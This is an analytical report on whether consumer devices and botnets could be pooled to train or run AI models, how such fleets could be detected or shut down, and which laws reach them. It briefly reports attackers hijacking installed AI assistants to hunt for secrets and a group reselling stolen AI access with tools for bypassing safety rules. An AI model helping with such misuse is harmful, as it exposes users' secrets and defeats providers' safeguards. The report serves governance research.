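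Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, warned in 2024 that someone in Beijing might be able to disable large numbers of Chinese cars on American roads at once. Ruter, Oslo's public transport company, tested a Chinese-made Yutong bus in 2025 and found that the manufacturer could access its battery and power controls through software updates, and so could in theory stop it. In May 2025, members of a US House committee asked the government to investigate Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoid and four-legged robots, after security researchers found a preinstalled remote-access service in one of its robot dogs.

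These officials worried about spying and sabotage, not about borrowed computing power. A government that wants computing power can usually get it more easily from datacenters on its own territory. A government short of AI chips, such as China's, would have a stronger motive to borrow it. But if China still has 10 percent of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2026, that share would be about 5 million H100-equivalents. All the cars that Nio, XPeng and Li Auto have sold nominally hold between 0.2 and 1.5 million in total, and most of those cars are already in China.

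## What attackers have pooled through botnets

Criminals have controlled far more devices than any volunteer project has enrolled. Google counted more than 10 million in a single botnet in 2025, about ten times the number that had joined Folding@home at the height of the pandemic. Most were cheap television boxes, which have very little computing power.

### How a botnet takes orders and earns money

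Each infected device runs a small program that regularly checks for instructions from the botnet's operator. In most botnets, the program contacts a command server, through which one operator can direct millions of devices. Police who seize that server or its domain name cut off all the devices at once. In a peer-to-peer botnet, such as ZeroAccess, the devices pass instructions to one another, so there is no central server to seize. The security company Symantec still managed to cut off a large portion of ZeroAccess's devices.

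Every connected device has computing power and an internet address, and a botnet's operator can sell both, as Huang, Dharmdasani and colleagues point out in *Botcoin*. Most operators sell the address, for example as a residential proxy, which relays a customer's traffic through somebody's home connection so that websites mistake the customer for an ordinary household. Operators also fake views of online advertisements, or order all their devices to flood a target with traffic until it fails, which is called a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. Some rent the whole botnet to other criminals.

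| Botnet | Devices | Main uses | Active | What ended or weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroAccess | Up to 9 million PCs, about 1 million online at once | Ad fraud, Bitcoin mining | 2011 to 2013 | Security companies and police cut off most devices |
| 911 S5 | Windows PCs behind 19 million addresses | Proxies | 2014 to 2024 | Police arrested the alleged operator |
| Mirai | About 600,000 cameras, routers and video recorders | Attacks | From 2016 | Its creators pleaded guilty in 2017, but others still use its code |
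| Smominru | 526,000 Windows machines, mostly servers | Monero mining | From 2017 | Lost about a third of its machines in 2018, but was still spreading in 2019 |
| Glupteba | More than 1 million computers and other devices | Account theft, proxies, mining | Before 2021 | Google sued in 2021, but it returned in 2022 |
| BadBox 2.0 | More than 10 million television boxes, tablets and projectors | Ad fraud, proxies | Known since 2025 | Researchers cut off 500,000 devices, but it grew again |
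| Aisuru | At least 700,000 routers and cameras | Attacks, proxies | 2024 to 2026 | Authorities seized servers and internet names in March 2026 |
| Kimwolf | About 2 million television boxes | Attacks, proxies | 2025 to 2026 | The same operation |
| Popa | Millions of television boxes | Proxies | From about 2022 | Researchers exposed it in June 2026 |

The Glupteba figure comes from Google's *Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief* (2021), and the BadBox count comes from its *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025). The BadBox devices ran an open version of Android without Google's security protections, and criminals had preinstalled malware on them. TechRadar's *Google sues alleged hackers behind BadBox 2.0 botnet which has infected millions* reports that the defendants allegedly sold access to the devices as proxies and used hidden browsers to click on advertisements.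 Another television botnet, Vo1d, had reached 1.6 million sets by February 2025, according to *Long Live The Vo1d Botnet* (Acey9, Turing and colleagues, 2025).

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributes Aisuru and Kimwolf to the same operators, who moved from infecting routers and cameras to infecting television boxes around August 2025. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) describes the operation against them and two smaller botnets, JackSkid and Mossad. Some of the four botnets' attacks reached about 30 terabits per second. Two million devices could produce that much traffic if each sent 15 megabits per second, which many home connections can do.

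Running a botnet of this size does not take a large organisation. The news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026) identified a 22-year-old Canadian as a core operator of Kimwolf, and its sources named a 15-year-old in Germany as the other main suspect.

### Why the counts are often too high

Researchers often estimate a botnet's size by taking control of a domain name that its devices contact and recording the IP addresses that connect. Proofpoint's *Smominru Monero mining botnet making millions for operators* reports 526,000 machines counted this way. But many home IP addresses change every few days, so one device can be counted several times. SecurityWeek reports that the Kimwolf botnet used about 12 million addresses a week, while the security company Synthient estimated just over 2 million infected devices. That is about six addresses per device. Address counts can also be too low, because all the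 devices in a home usually share one address.

The largest recent figure also counts addresses rather than devices. ThreatCluster's *Proliferation of Residential Proxy Botnets Threatens Cybersecurity* (2026) cites an estimate by the network company Lumen of nearly 60 million compromised addresses. At Kimwolf's ratio of addresses to devices, that would be about 10 million devices.

Proxy sellers exaggerate much more. IPIDEA, a Chinese proxy company, advertised nearly 900,000 proxies in Australia and almost 150,000 in New Zealand, according to iTnews' *AI data hunger feeding a shadowy proxy ecosystem*. Synthient had seen 50,902 IPIDEA addresses in the two countries over the previous week, about a twentieth of the advertised number.

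Totals can also include devices that an operator has already lost. Published estimates for ZeroAccess ranged from 1.2 to 9 million computers, but only about 1 million were online, and so available for computing, at a time. KrebsOnSecurity reports that newer botnets were competing for the same vulnerable devices, so the Justice Department's total of more than 3 million devices for the four botnets of 2026 may count some twice.

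### What stolen computing has earned

Hidden cryptocurrency mining is the closest precedent for stolen AI computing, because its operators sell calculations. In *Botcoin* (2014), Huang and colleagues examined more than 2,000 malicious mining programs to find out where the money went. Miners usually join a pool, a service that combines their work and divides the reward, so each program needed an account or a Bitcoin wallet for the pool to pay. Because Bitcoin payments are public, the researchers could add up only what pools had paid into each botnet's wallets.

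They identified ten mining operations, which earned at least $118,000 in 2012 and 2013. One of them, BMControl, had about 16,000 infected computers online each day and earned about $46,000 in a year, or less than $3 per computer. For ZeroAccess they could trace only one wallet, with about $8,300. They estimated the electricity behind that income from the wallet's average mining speed of 3 billion guesses per second, assuming that an infected computer made 4 million guesses per second and used 30 watts:

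3 billion ÷ 4 million = 750 computers

750 × 30 watts × 8,760 hours × $0.10 per kilowatt-hour ≈ $19,700

The victims thus paid more than twice what the operators earned. Symantec estimated that ZeroAccess used $560,887 of electricity a day to produce $2,165 in bitcoins. The two estimates are based on different assumptions about mining speed and power use, but in both, mining was profitable only because the victims paid for the electricity.

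By November 2013 specialised machines had taken over. Even with a bitcoin at about $1,100, a basic PC that mined all day would have earned:

86,400 seconds × 4 million guesses × 8.22 × 10⁻¹⁸ bitcoins per guess × $1,100 ≈ 0.3 cents

Huang and colleagues still expected large botnets to keep mining some currency, because an operator who had already infected a computer to fake advertising clicks could also mine on its idle processor at little extra cost. The same reasoning would apply to AI work. But ZeroAccess's operators switched off their mining software before Bitcoin's price rose in early 2013, according to Wyke (2013), and the botnet continued with ad fraud.

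Miners later moved to Monero, a currency designed so that specialised machines have little advantage over ordinary processors. In *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019) examined about 4.5 million malicious programs, of which 1.2 million were involved in mining. They grouped programs that shared wallets or servers into campaigns, then looked up the payments that mining pools had published. They found that 2,235 campaigns had mined at least 4.37 percent of all Monero in circulation, worth about $58 million when the pools paid it out. The ten largest campaigns earned more than all the others combined, and one earned $20 million.

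Smominru shows what a single machine was worth. Proofpoint estimated its income at about $8,500 a day in early 2018:

$8,500 ÷ 526,000 machines ≈ 1.6 cents per machine per day

After Proofpoint asked the mining pool to block the Smominru botnet's wallet, the operators moved to a new wallet but seem to have lost about a third of their machines in the process. They later rebuilt the botnet, and Akamai reports that it infected more than 4,900 networks in one month.

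Websites have also mined cryptocurrency on visitors' computers without infecting them. The code ran inside the browser and stopped when the visitor left the page. Coinhive, the main company offering this service, closed in 2019 after Monero's price fell. A website could similarly use Chrome's built-in language model for its own tasks, but only while the visitor stayed on the page.

### Why most operators sell connections

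A camera or router is almost useless for mining, but its internet address can be worth as much as a gaming computer's. Demand for addresses is also high. The American government alleged in 2024 that the operator of 911 S5 had received about $99 million between 2018 and July 2022 from selling access to the addresses of infected Windows computers, which could also have been used for mining. That is considerably more than all the Monero campaigns in Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil's study earned over a similar length of time.

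AI companies have added to that demand indirectly. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that Aisuru and other sources had created a glut of proxies, which data collectors working for AI projects used to copy websites that would otherwise have blocked them. Popa's television boxes relayed similar traffic for four years. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that researchers from several security firms had linked that botnet to NetNut, a proxy service run by a Nasdaq-listed company. These botnets may well have helped gather data for AI training, but they contributed no computation.

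Selling AI computing would be harder than selling proxies or mined coins. A mining pool accepts work from anyone, can check each answer almost instantly, and pays automatically. An AI customer would have to send documents to a criminal's network of strangers' devices, pay the criminal, and find some way to check the results. An operator could avoid needing customers by using the computing personally, for instance to write fraudulent messages, but one person would rarely need millions of devices.

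### What two million television boxes could compute

A cheap television box typically has four slow processor cores, 1 to 2 gigabytes of memory and no neural processor. Manufacturers rarely publish a TOPS figure for such chips, but 0.05 to 0.1 TOPS is a reasonable assumption. A botnet the size of Kimwolf would then have a nominal capacity of:

2 million × 0.05 to 0.1 TOPS ÷ 1,979 ≈ 50 to 100 H100-equivalents

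This is less than one ten-thousandth of Colossus 2's capacity. Ten million boxes, the number in BadBox 2.0, would hold 250 to 500 H100-equivalents.

A box with 2 gigabytes of memory could generate text with a compressed model of 1 billion parameters. If half the boxes were available at any time and each wrote 3 tokens per second, they would together produce:

2 million × 0.50 × 3 = 3 million tokens per second

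Datacenter chips are extremely fast with models this small. An H100 serving many users at 30 percent of its peak could generate almost 300,000 tokens per second with the same model, so ten H100s would match the whole botnet. If memory limits cut each H100 to a fifth of that speed, 50 would be enough. At $2.50 an hour each, renting ten would cost $600 a day, and renting 50 would cost $3,000.

The operator would therefore earn at most 0.03 to 0.15 cents per box per day. If proxy traffic sold for ten cents a gigabyte, far below usual retail prices, the operator could earn the same by relaying 3 to 15 megabytes a day through each box, about the size of a few photographs.

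Training is even less practical. A box with 1 gigabyte of free memory could hold a model of about 60 million parameters during ordinary training, less than one hundredth the size of Pluralis-8B.

A much smaller botnet of more powerful machines would be more useful. If the 14,000 gaming computers that ESEA's software took over in 2013 had today's graphics cards, at 100 to 400 TOPS each, they would hold 700 to 2,800 H100-equivalents, at least seven times the capacity of the two million television boxes. Smominru's servers fall in between, with about 270 H100-equivalents at an assumed 1 TOPS each.

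ZeroAccess had about a million PCs online at once, which gives a rough upper estimate for a modern botnet. If a third of them could run AI models, as in the Stanford estimate for American computers, and those averaged 43 to 150 TOPS:

1 million × ⅓ × 43 to 150 TOPS ÷ 1,979 ≈ 7,000 to 25,000 H100-equivalents

Infected computers are probably older than the average American computer, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, this would be more capacity than any volunteer AI project has assembled, and an attacker would not need anyone to sign up. The estimate is only about 1 to 2 percent of Colossus 2's capacity.

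The largest recent botnets consist of devices with little computing power, mainly because nobody maintains the security of those devices. Many cheap boxes never receive an update, and some arrive already infected. Phones and PCs get regular security updates, and phones and most cars also check software for the manufacturer's signature. The devices with the most AI capacity therefore tend to be the hardest to take over in large numbers, although past flaws show that this protection can fail.

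### Flaws that opened many robots or vehicles at once

In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep on an American highway from miles away, with a journalist at the wheel. They got in through the entertainment system's mobile connection and from there reached the transmission and brakes. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles, and the mobile network blocked the connection the researchers had used. None of the vulnerable cars had an AI computer, so an attacker could have pooled at most the modest processors behind their dashboard screens.

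Botnets already include some car equipment. Google's lawsuit, quoted by the technology journalist Lyons, lists "after-sale car infotainment systems" among the devices in the BadBox 2.0 botnet. These are cheap screens that owners add to their cars, separate from any computer that helps with driving.

Unitree's robots were more exposed. In 2025, researchers found a remote-access service in its Go1 robot dog that had connected 1,919 robots. Anyone with the right key could log in to any robot that was online, run programs on it, and reach the small Nvidia computers that processed its camera images. Each of these computers performs about half a trillion operations per second. With one to three per robot, all 1,919 robots together would have had the computing capacity of 0.5 to 1.5 H100s.

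Researchers disclosed another flaw that September, in the wireless setup of Unitree's newer robot dogs and humanoids. It let anyone within Bluetooth range take full control of a robot's main computer, and one hijacked robot could attack others nearby. Research versions of these robots also carry an Nvidia computer for AI, rated at up to 100 TOPS. It is connected to the main computer, so an intruder could probably have reached it too. Ten thousand robots with this Nvidia computer would have about 500 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, at least five times as much as two million television boxes. But most of Unitree's robots are cheaper models without it, and Bluetooth's short range would have made it hard to take over robots in different cities.

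A flaw in a manufacturer's servers can expose devices anywhere. In February 2026, a man who wanted to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller discovered that DJI's servers also gave him access to about 7,000 other people's vacuums. He could drive them, watch through their cameras and listen through their microphones. DJI fixed the flaw within days. He could only send commands that the vacuums already accepted, and could not install his own program. To run his own computations on them, he would have needed a second flaw, in the robots or in DJI's update system.

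That distinction also matters for cars and phones. Apps that let owners unlock a car or check its battery depend on company servers, and a mistake in those servers can expose a whole fleet. But an intruder who can unlock a million cars still can't run an AI model on them without getting a program past the signature check, either by obtaining the manufacturer's private key or by finding a flaw in the check.

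### Botnets and AI work

There is no documented case of a botnet of consumer devices training an AI model or selling answers from one. The nearest cases involve servers. In 2025, attackers took over machines running Ray, a program that developers use to spread AI jobs across many computers. Some of these machines had Nvidia A100 datacenter chips, among the best hardware any botnet has held, and the attackers used them mainly to mine cryptocurrency. The attackers had suitable chips, fast connections and software built for AI, so technical obstacles alone do not explain why they chose mining. Mining was probably an easier way to make money than AI work.

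Other attackers have used their victims' access to AI services instead of their chips. In August 2025, criminals inserted malicious code into Nx, a popular tool for building software. The code searched programmers' computers for passwords and keys, using AI assistants already installed there. Those assistants' models ran in datacenters, so the attackers could use a leading model without needing the infected machine's computing power to run it.

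### Stolen cloud accounts as a substitute

Criminals who want AI computing can steal access to a datacenter. In May 2024, the security company Sysdig described attackers who used stolen cloud passwords to run commercial language models at the account holders' expense, a practice it called LLMjacking. It estimated that a victim could lose up to $46,000 a day. That is 15 to 77 times the daily value of the text that two million television boxes could generate, and it would buy text from a far better model than the boxes could run.

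A market for stolen access to AI models already exists. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer keys to enter its service for running OpenAI's models. The group resold the access, along with tools for bypassing the service's safety rules.

Cloud companies also lose raw computing power to fraud. Charles Parks, a man from Nebraska, used false business names to obtain more than $3.5 million of computing from two cloud providers in 2021 without paying. He used it to mine cryptocurrency worth about $970,000, and in 2025 a court sentenced him to a year and a day in prison. At today's rental price, $3.5 million would buy:

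$3.5 million ÷ $2.50 per hour ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 160 H100s for a year

At today's prices, one person using fake companies therefore obtained more usable AI capacity than a botnet of two million television boxes could provide. That capacity would also have included fast connections and enough memory for large models.

Stolen accounts are much less useful for training a leading model. Cloud companies limit how many chips a new customer can use, and training GPT-4 on 20,000 H100s for 39 days would cost about $47 million at $2.50 per chip-hour. The provider would notice unpaid charges on that scale long before the run finished and could then close the account.

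### What takedowns achieve

Taking down a botnet is slower and less final, because the infected devices belong to people who may never learn about the infection. Seizing a command server leaves the malware and the original flaw on each device. By March 2025, researchers had cut off 500,000 BadBox 2.0 devices from their operators, but the FBI later reported that the botnet was growing again as people bought more infected products, according to Red Hot Cyber. After Kimwolf lost servers in December 2025, its developers responded with a new version, which Unit 42 found on February 3, 2026.

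The March 2026 operation went further, because Canadian and German police also acted against the suspected operators. But by July, ThreatCluster was reporting that some botnets had returned to their earlier size after recent takedowns. Several botnets have lasted for more than a year, long enough to complete a large training run. Weak hardware has limited the use of botnets for AI far more than police action has.

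## Whether a pooled fleet would be noticed and could be stopped

The Popa botnet relayed strangers' internet traffic through millions of television boxes for about four years before security researchers exposed it. The boxes did little computing, but outsiders can evidently use a fleet for years without most of its owners noticing. A large datacenter is harder to overlook because it has physical and commercial signs that device fleets mostly lack.

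### Signs of a datacenter

Electricity companies already detect unusual power use by customers far smaller than a datacenter. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that 16 H100s draw about 26 kilowatts including cooling, roughly 20 times the average American household's use. Sacramento's electricity company gave police lists of customers whose use averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts. In 2018, the company serving Chelan County, Washington, found cryptocurrency miners in private homes by watching for sustained jumps in use.

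Devices in a pool would stay well below these levels. A gaming card that draws 400 watts for 12 hours a night adds an average of 200 watts, which would raise a typical household's average draw from 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts. That household would need seven such cards running day and night to pass Sacramento's limit. A phone that draws 5 watts on the same schedule would add an average of 2.5 watts. Yet 300 million phones working at once would together draw 1.5 gigawatts, more than the computing equipment at Amazon's New Carlisle site.

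Electricity companies can also detect theft by comparing the power they send down a neighbourhood line with the total on their customers' meters. BC Hydro, in British Columbia, used this method against cannabis growers who were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 growing sites at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts. The company eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent. This method would not reveal a device fleet, because the owners' meters record the electricity it uses and the owners pay for it.

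Analysts find datacenters in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that this works reliably above about 10 megawatts, enough to power some 10,000 H100s. A datacenter of that size fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs a row of cooling towers, which only 3 percent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have. The 10-megawatt figure rests on a single test of a program that classifies satellite images, so better methods might find smaller sites. They would still not find phones and cars, whose heat is spread across all the places where their owners keep them.

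Chip sales are a third sign. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate from Epoch AI's data that researchers can trace about 78 percent of the world's AI chips to the companies that own them. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* (March 2025), Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that governments could track these purchases even if companies spread their chips over many sites, since only about a dozen companies owned enough for a leading model. Devices, however, are sold one at a time to millions of customers who buy them for ordinary reasons. A manufacturer's sales figures show roughly how much capacity it could command, but not whether it has used any of it.

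Companies that train one model in several datacenters also need very fast connections between them. Transformer quotes the analyst Dylan Patel, who said that Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to link its sites. A pooled fleet would instead use the internet connections that the devices' owners already have.

Cloud companies can observe how customers use their chips. Ansari reports that programs trained on datacenter records recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy, although nobody had systematically tested whether customers could mislead them. Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* that cloud companies could probably use their records to detect a training run that a developer had split up to avoid regulation. A manufacturer that used its customers' phones would not need a cloud company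 for most of the work, so no independent record of that work would exist.

Datacenters also need staff who might talk. Parshall estimates that a group of 16 chips needs a technician's attention about once a year, and notes that electricians, internet providers and building staff might recognise an unusual installation. Owners charge, repair and replace their own devices, so a fleet needs no technicians. Only the people who write the software and run the servers would have to know about the work.

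### What owners and outsiders have noticed

Outsiders can examine a fleet's devices much more easily than a datacenter's chips because they own the devices. Alexander Hanff documented Chrome's installation of an AI model using a single Mac, and Engadget's reporter confirmed it on another. Two weeks earlier, according to That Privacy Guy, Hanff had reported that Anthropic's desktop program was adding a connection to seven web browsers without asking.

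A small sample of devices can be enough to find a widespread program. If an operator runs a program on a randomly chosen share *p* of its devices, and a researcher examines *n* of them, the chance of finding it at least once is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the program runs on 10 percent of devices, examining 29 devices gives a researcher a 95 percent chance of finding it. If it runs on 0.05 percent, the researcher would have to examine about 6,000 for the same chance. Parshall makes a similar calculation for 131 hidden sites with 16 datacenter chips each. Inspectors would have to visit about 2,650 American businesses a year for two years to have a 95 percent chance of finding one site. They would also need legal authority to enter, whereas a researcher can buy phones to examine without it.

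Both calculations assume that whoever looks will recognise what they find. A researcher can see that a program is using the processor and sending data, but encryption may hide whose work it is doing. People also overlook visible signs. Users had been posting about Chrome's model folder in online forums for more than a year before Hanff's report attracted wide attention.

Past cases came to light at very different speeds:

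| Activity | Who exposed it | Time before exposure |
|---|---|---|
| ESEA's Bitcoin mining on customers' computers | Customers who noticed the heavy use | Less than three weeks |
| Apple's slowing of iPhones with worn batteries | The maker of a speed test | 11 months |
| Tesla employees' sharing of footage from customers' cars | Former employees, in interviews with Reuters | Up to four years |
| Popa's use of television boxes | Security researchers | About four years |

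Only ESEA's software did heavy computing, and it was discovered the fastest. Owners would probably notice intensive AI work on a gaming computer just as fast, because the graphics card would be hot and noisy. Such work would be less noticeable on a phone charging overnight. The table includes only activity that has been discovered, so it can't show how often such activity stays secret.

Apple and Google run the main app stores and can remove other companies' programs from them. In 2014 Google removed five wallpaper apps after the security company Lookout found that they were mining Bitcoin on people's phones. The stores are a much weaker check on Apple and Google themselves, which also issue system updates. Network companies can help find botnets by identifying the servers that infected devices contact, but a phone normally contacts its manufacturer's servers every day, so that traffic would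 not stand out.

Payments leave records too. Researchers traced the earnings of mining botnets because mining pools paid the botnets' operators through public Bitcoin wallets. A manufacturer that sold its customers' computing power would have buyers, contracts and revenue, which auditors and tax authorities could examine. It would leave fewer financial traces if it used the computing power for its own models.

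### Whistleblowers and state intelligence

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider how governments such as those of the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. They expect that large-scale attempts to pool consumer hardware "would likely be detectable via whistleblowers or state intelligence", but give no example. They also warn that if pooled gaming cards became good enough for training, preventing their misuse could seriously intrude on people's privacy.

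The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) advocates an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. Its paper *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that a secret network of datacenter chips would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and that its organisers could not rely on all the technicians to keep quiet. Inspectors who found one site could also follow its connections to others. MIRI's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking and forensic accounting as countermeasures. Much of this does not apply to device fleets, whose chips are already in customers' hands and need no visiting technicians.

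Whistleblowers would matter most if a manufacturer misused its own fleet. At Google, several people would normally see any new use of its system for training on phones, because the company reviews code internally. But employees may face legal risks if they speak out, especially about a secret government order. Foreign researchers could still examine any phones or cars the manufacturer had exported.

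A botnet has few potential whistleblowers, since one or two people can run it. Security companies have still found botnets by studying infected devices and the servers they contact. Volunteer projects can be discovered without whistleblowers or spies, because they have to advertise for members, and a government employee could join like anyone else.

Scher and Thiergart are therefore probably right that somebody would discover a very large pool, though customers and security researchers made most of the past discoveries. Discovery might also come late. Nobody explained Apple's slowdown for 11 months, which is long enough for most training runs, although devices' memory and network limits would still restrict what an operator could train.

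### Who could switch a fleet off

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that training outside a single large datacenter is harder to detect and may be harder to stop. How hard it is to stop depends on who coordinates it. They call training "distributed" when one organisation coordinates computers in several places, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-4.5 in more than one datacenter, and "decentralised" when community members contribute computers and no central organisation is in charge.

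By these definitions, a manufacturer that trained a model on its customers' phones would be doing distributed training, even if the phones were in a hundred million homes. Its servers would hand out the jobs and combine the results, so the training would end when the servers stopped. The manufacturer could also remove the program with an update. Owners may be able to turn it off themselves. Kerns reported in August 2026 that people could turn off Chrome's local AI features in the browser's settings.

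Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a datacenter's operator can cut the power to every chip from one place. A fleet operator can't do that, but it can stop sending work to the devices almost as quickly. More seriously, a government can stop a fleet this way only if the operator obeys. An American court could order Google to stop a job on Android phones. It would have far less power over a Chinese carmaker's servers in China. The American government could block the cars' connection to those servers, but the cars might then miss safety updates.

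Most volunteer projects also have a central server. SETI@home's organisers ended the search by no longer sending out work. Most botnets depend on a command server too, but police have to find it before they can seize it.

Kryś and colleagues describe two kinds of central control that a fully decentralised network would do without: a server that combines everyone's updates, and an organisation that assigns work and monitors the computers. In a peer-to-peer network, the computers would do both jobs among themselves. New members could join without anyone's approval, and other members would check their work using cryptographic proofs. If one computer failed, the rest would reorganise and continue, and a replacement could copy what it needed from them. There would be no central server for police to seize and no company that a court could order to shut the network down.

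No training network had reached that point when Kryś and colleagues wrote in July 2025. Prime Intellect organised INTELLECT-1, their example of decentralised training, so the boundary between their two categories is unclear in practice. Pluralis-8B, trained a year later, also had a centre, since Pluralis could have ended the training by turning off its own machines.

Even a leaderless network would depend on its members. Training suffers when too many exchanges between machines fail, as happened in Pluralis's smaller tests, so a network might stop working long before every member had left. Folding@home lost nearly all its new volunteers without anyone shutting it down. A government could also pressure the people who maintain the software or pay the participants, but it would have to deal with many people, possibly in many countries.

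Alexander Long, the founder of Pluralis, discussed the lack of an off-switch in *Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), but argued that decentralised development would reduce the risks from leading models overall. Pluralis builds decentralised networks, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralisation is good. They see limiting the power of a few large companies as a possible benefit, and think governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay well behind the leading ones and good defences exist. So far, models trained over the internet have stayed well behind.

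### Models that run on their owners' machines

A model that runs by itself on its owner's computer exchanges nothing with other devices, so there is no network to observe or shut down. An electricity company would see power use much like that of a video game. The owner may not know the model is running either, since TrendAI found that websites can use Chrome's model without any visible sign.

Scher and Thiergart explain that monitoring inference is difficult because inspectors have to know about every running copy of a model. They suggest keeping a dangerous model's parameters in a few secure, closely monitored datacenters. Protection against the most capable governments could take many years to develop, so they want work on it to start early. Securing the parameters would not help with models whose developers have already published them, because anyone may have a copy.

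*Beyond Training* rates 20 methods of overseeing inference and finds that 15 already have a technical basis in commercial use. But someone who runs an open model at home has no commercial provider to check their identity, keep records or cut off access. The paper also notes that monitoring individual questions threatens privacy more than monitoring training runs does.

Kryś and colleagues argue that publishing a model has not given everyone the means to run it on a large scale, because running many copies takes expensive chips that are usually in datacenters. A peer-to-peer network for inference could weaken that limit. Such a network would produce a little observable traffic, as would a manufacturer's fleet that answered questions for paying customers. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes up about 4 kilobytes, while one participant's update in the Covenant-72B training run took up 2 gigabytes,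 about 500,000 times as much.

Reinforcement learning would produce more traffic than ordinary inference, because the devices would have to keep downloading new versions of the model. Transformer warned in March 2025 that a shift towards this kind of training could make AI development harder to monitor, because it requires neither large sites nor new fibre connections. If a manufacturer organised the work, its servers would still handle every job and result, so investigators would learn much more from those servers than from watching the network.

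## Which rules reach consumer devices and what has been proposed

Most AI laws with a numerical threshold base it on the computation used to train a model, so they treat a model trained on a device fleet like any other. A few rules and proposals count hardware instead, but most of these describe something like a datacenter, so they usually don't cover a fleet.

### Laws that count training computation

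The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 requires developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish safety information and report incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Neither law depends on where the chips are, so a manufacturer that trained such a model on its customers' phones would have the same duties as a company that used a datacenter.

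Both laws rely on developers to report their own models. The EU gives developers two weeks to notify the European Commission once a model passes the threshold, or once they know that it will. A false report would be especially hard to disprove if a manufacturer used its own fleet, because no cloud company would have records of the work. Both laws also place their duties on a developer, and a peer-to-peer network may not have one.

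No fleet has come close to either threshold. Covenant-72B, the largest known training run over the internet, used about 1/20 as much computation as the EU's threshold and 1/200 as much as California's. Running a finished model doesn't count toward either threshold, so neither would apply if Tesla rented out parked cars to answer questions with a model someone else had published, however many cars took part.

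### The cluster test in the 2023 executive order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had a threshold for hardware as well as one for training. Companies had to tell the government about any large computing cluster they owned and where it was. To count as a cluster, the machines had to pass three tests, which Tesla's existing cars would have met only in part:

| Test | Requirement | Tesla's fleet | Result |
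|---|---|---|---|
| Location | All machines in one datacenter | Millions of driveways and car parks | Fails |
| Network | More than 100 gigabits per second between machines | Home uploads of about 60 megabits per second | Fails by a factor of about 1,700 |
| Capacity | At least 10²⁰ operations per second | 2.0 to 3.4 × 10²¹ | Passes 20 to 34 times over |

The Commerce Department later proposed raising the network requirement to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded fleets even more clearly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

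The location and network tests made sense for finding places where a company could train a leading model quickly. Without them, the order would have covered far more companies. About 3.3 million phones at 30 TOPS reach 10²⁰ operations per second, and Apple and Samsung each sell that many in less than three weeks.

### Bills before Congress

Three bills on advanced AI were before Congress in early December 2026. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

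The version of the *FRONTIER Act* that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 uses the same threshold as California, 10²⁶ operations. Its definitions contain no threshold for hardware. The count includes computation for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which matters for fleets because reinforcement learning suits scattered devices better than ordinary training does. The bill would let the regulator raise the threshold but not lower it.

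The bill's stricter duties apply only to "large" developers, which must have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The test counts money the developer has paid or owes, so chips and electricity supplied by customers would not count. Apple or Google would pass the test anyway, but a smaller manufacturer with a large fleet might not. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that it would create the first federal registry of large frontier developers. The registry would list companies that train leading models, but not those that only control a lot of hardware.

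The provisions of MONITOR and SAFE AI that Hashim and colleagues describe also concern models and their developers. Whether either bill would cover a fleet depends on how its final text defines "model" and "developer". SAFE AI's evaluators would have the best chance of noticing a pooled fleet, because they could see the servers that assign the work. They would have that access only if the manufacturer counted as an AI developer.

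### Gaming cards and export controls

American export controls do reach some consumer hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, scores each chip by multiplying its speed in TOPS by the number of bits in each operation. Under the rules of October 2023, a chip that is not meant for datacenters needs a licence for China if it scores at least 4,800, which is 600 TOPS at 8 bits:

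Phone: 30 TOPS × 8 bits = 240

Tesla's AI4 computer: 245 to 500 TOPS × 8 bits ≈ 2,000 to 4,000

Nvidia RTX 4090 gaming card: 660 TOPS × 8 bits ≈ 5,300

The fastest gaming cards therefore needed a licence, but BIS could grant them an exception because Nvidia does not design or market them for datacenters. Tesla's AI5 would score at least 16,000, about the same as an H100. Tesla might find it hard to claim the same exception, since Musk has said AI5 will go into datacenters as well as robots.

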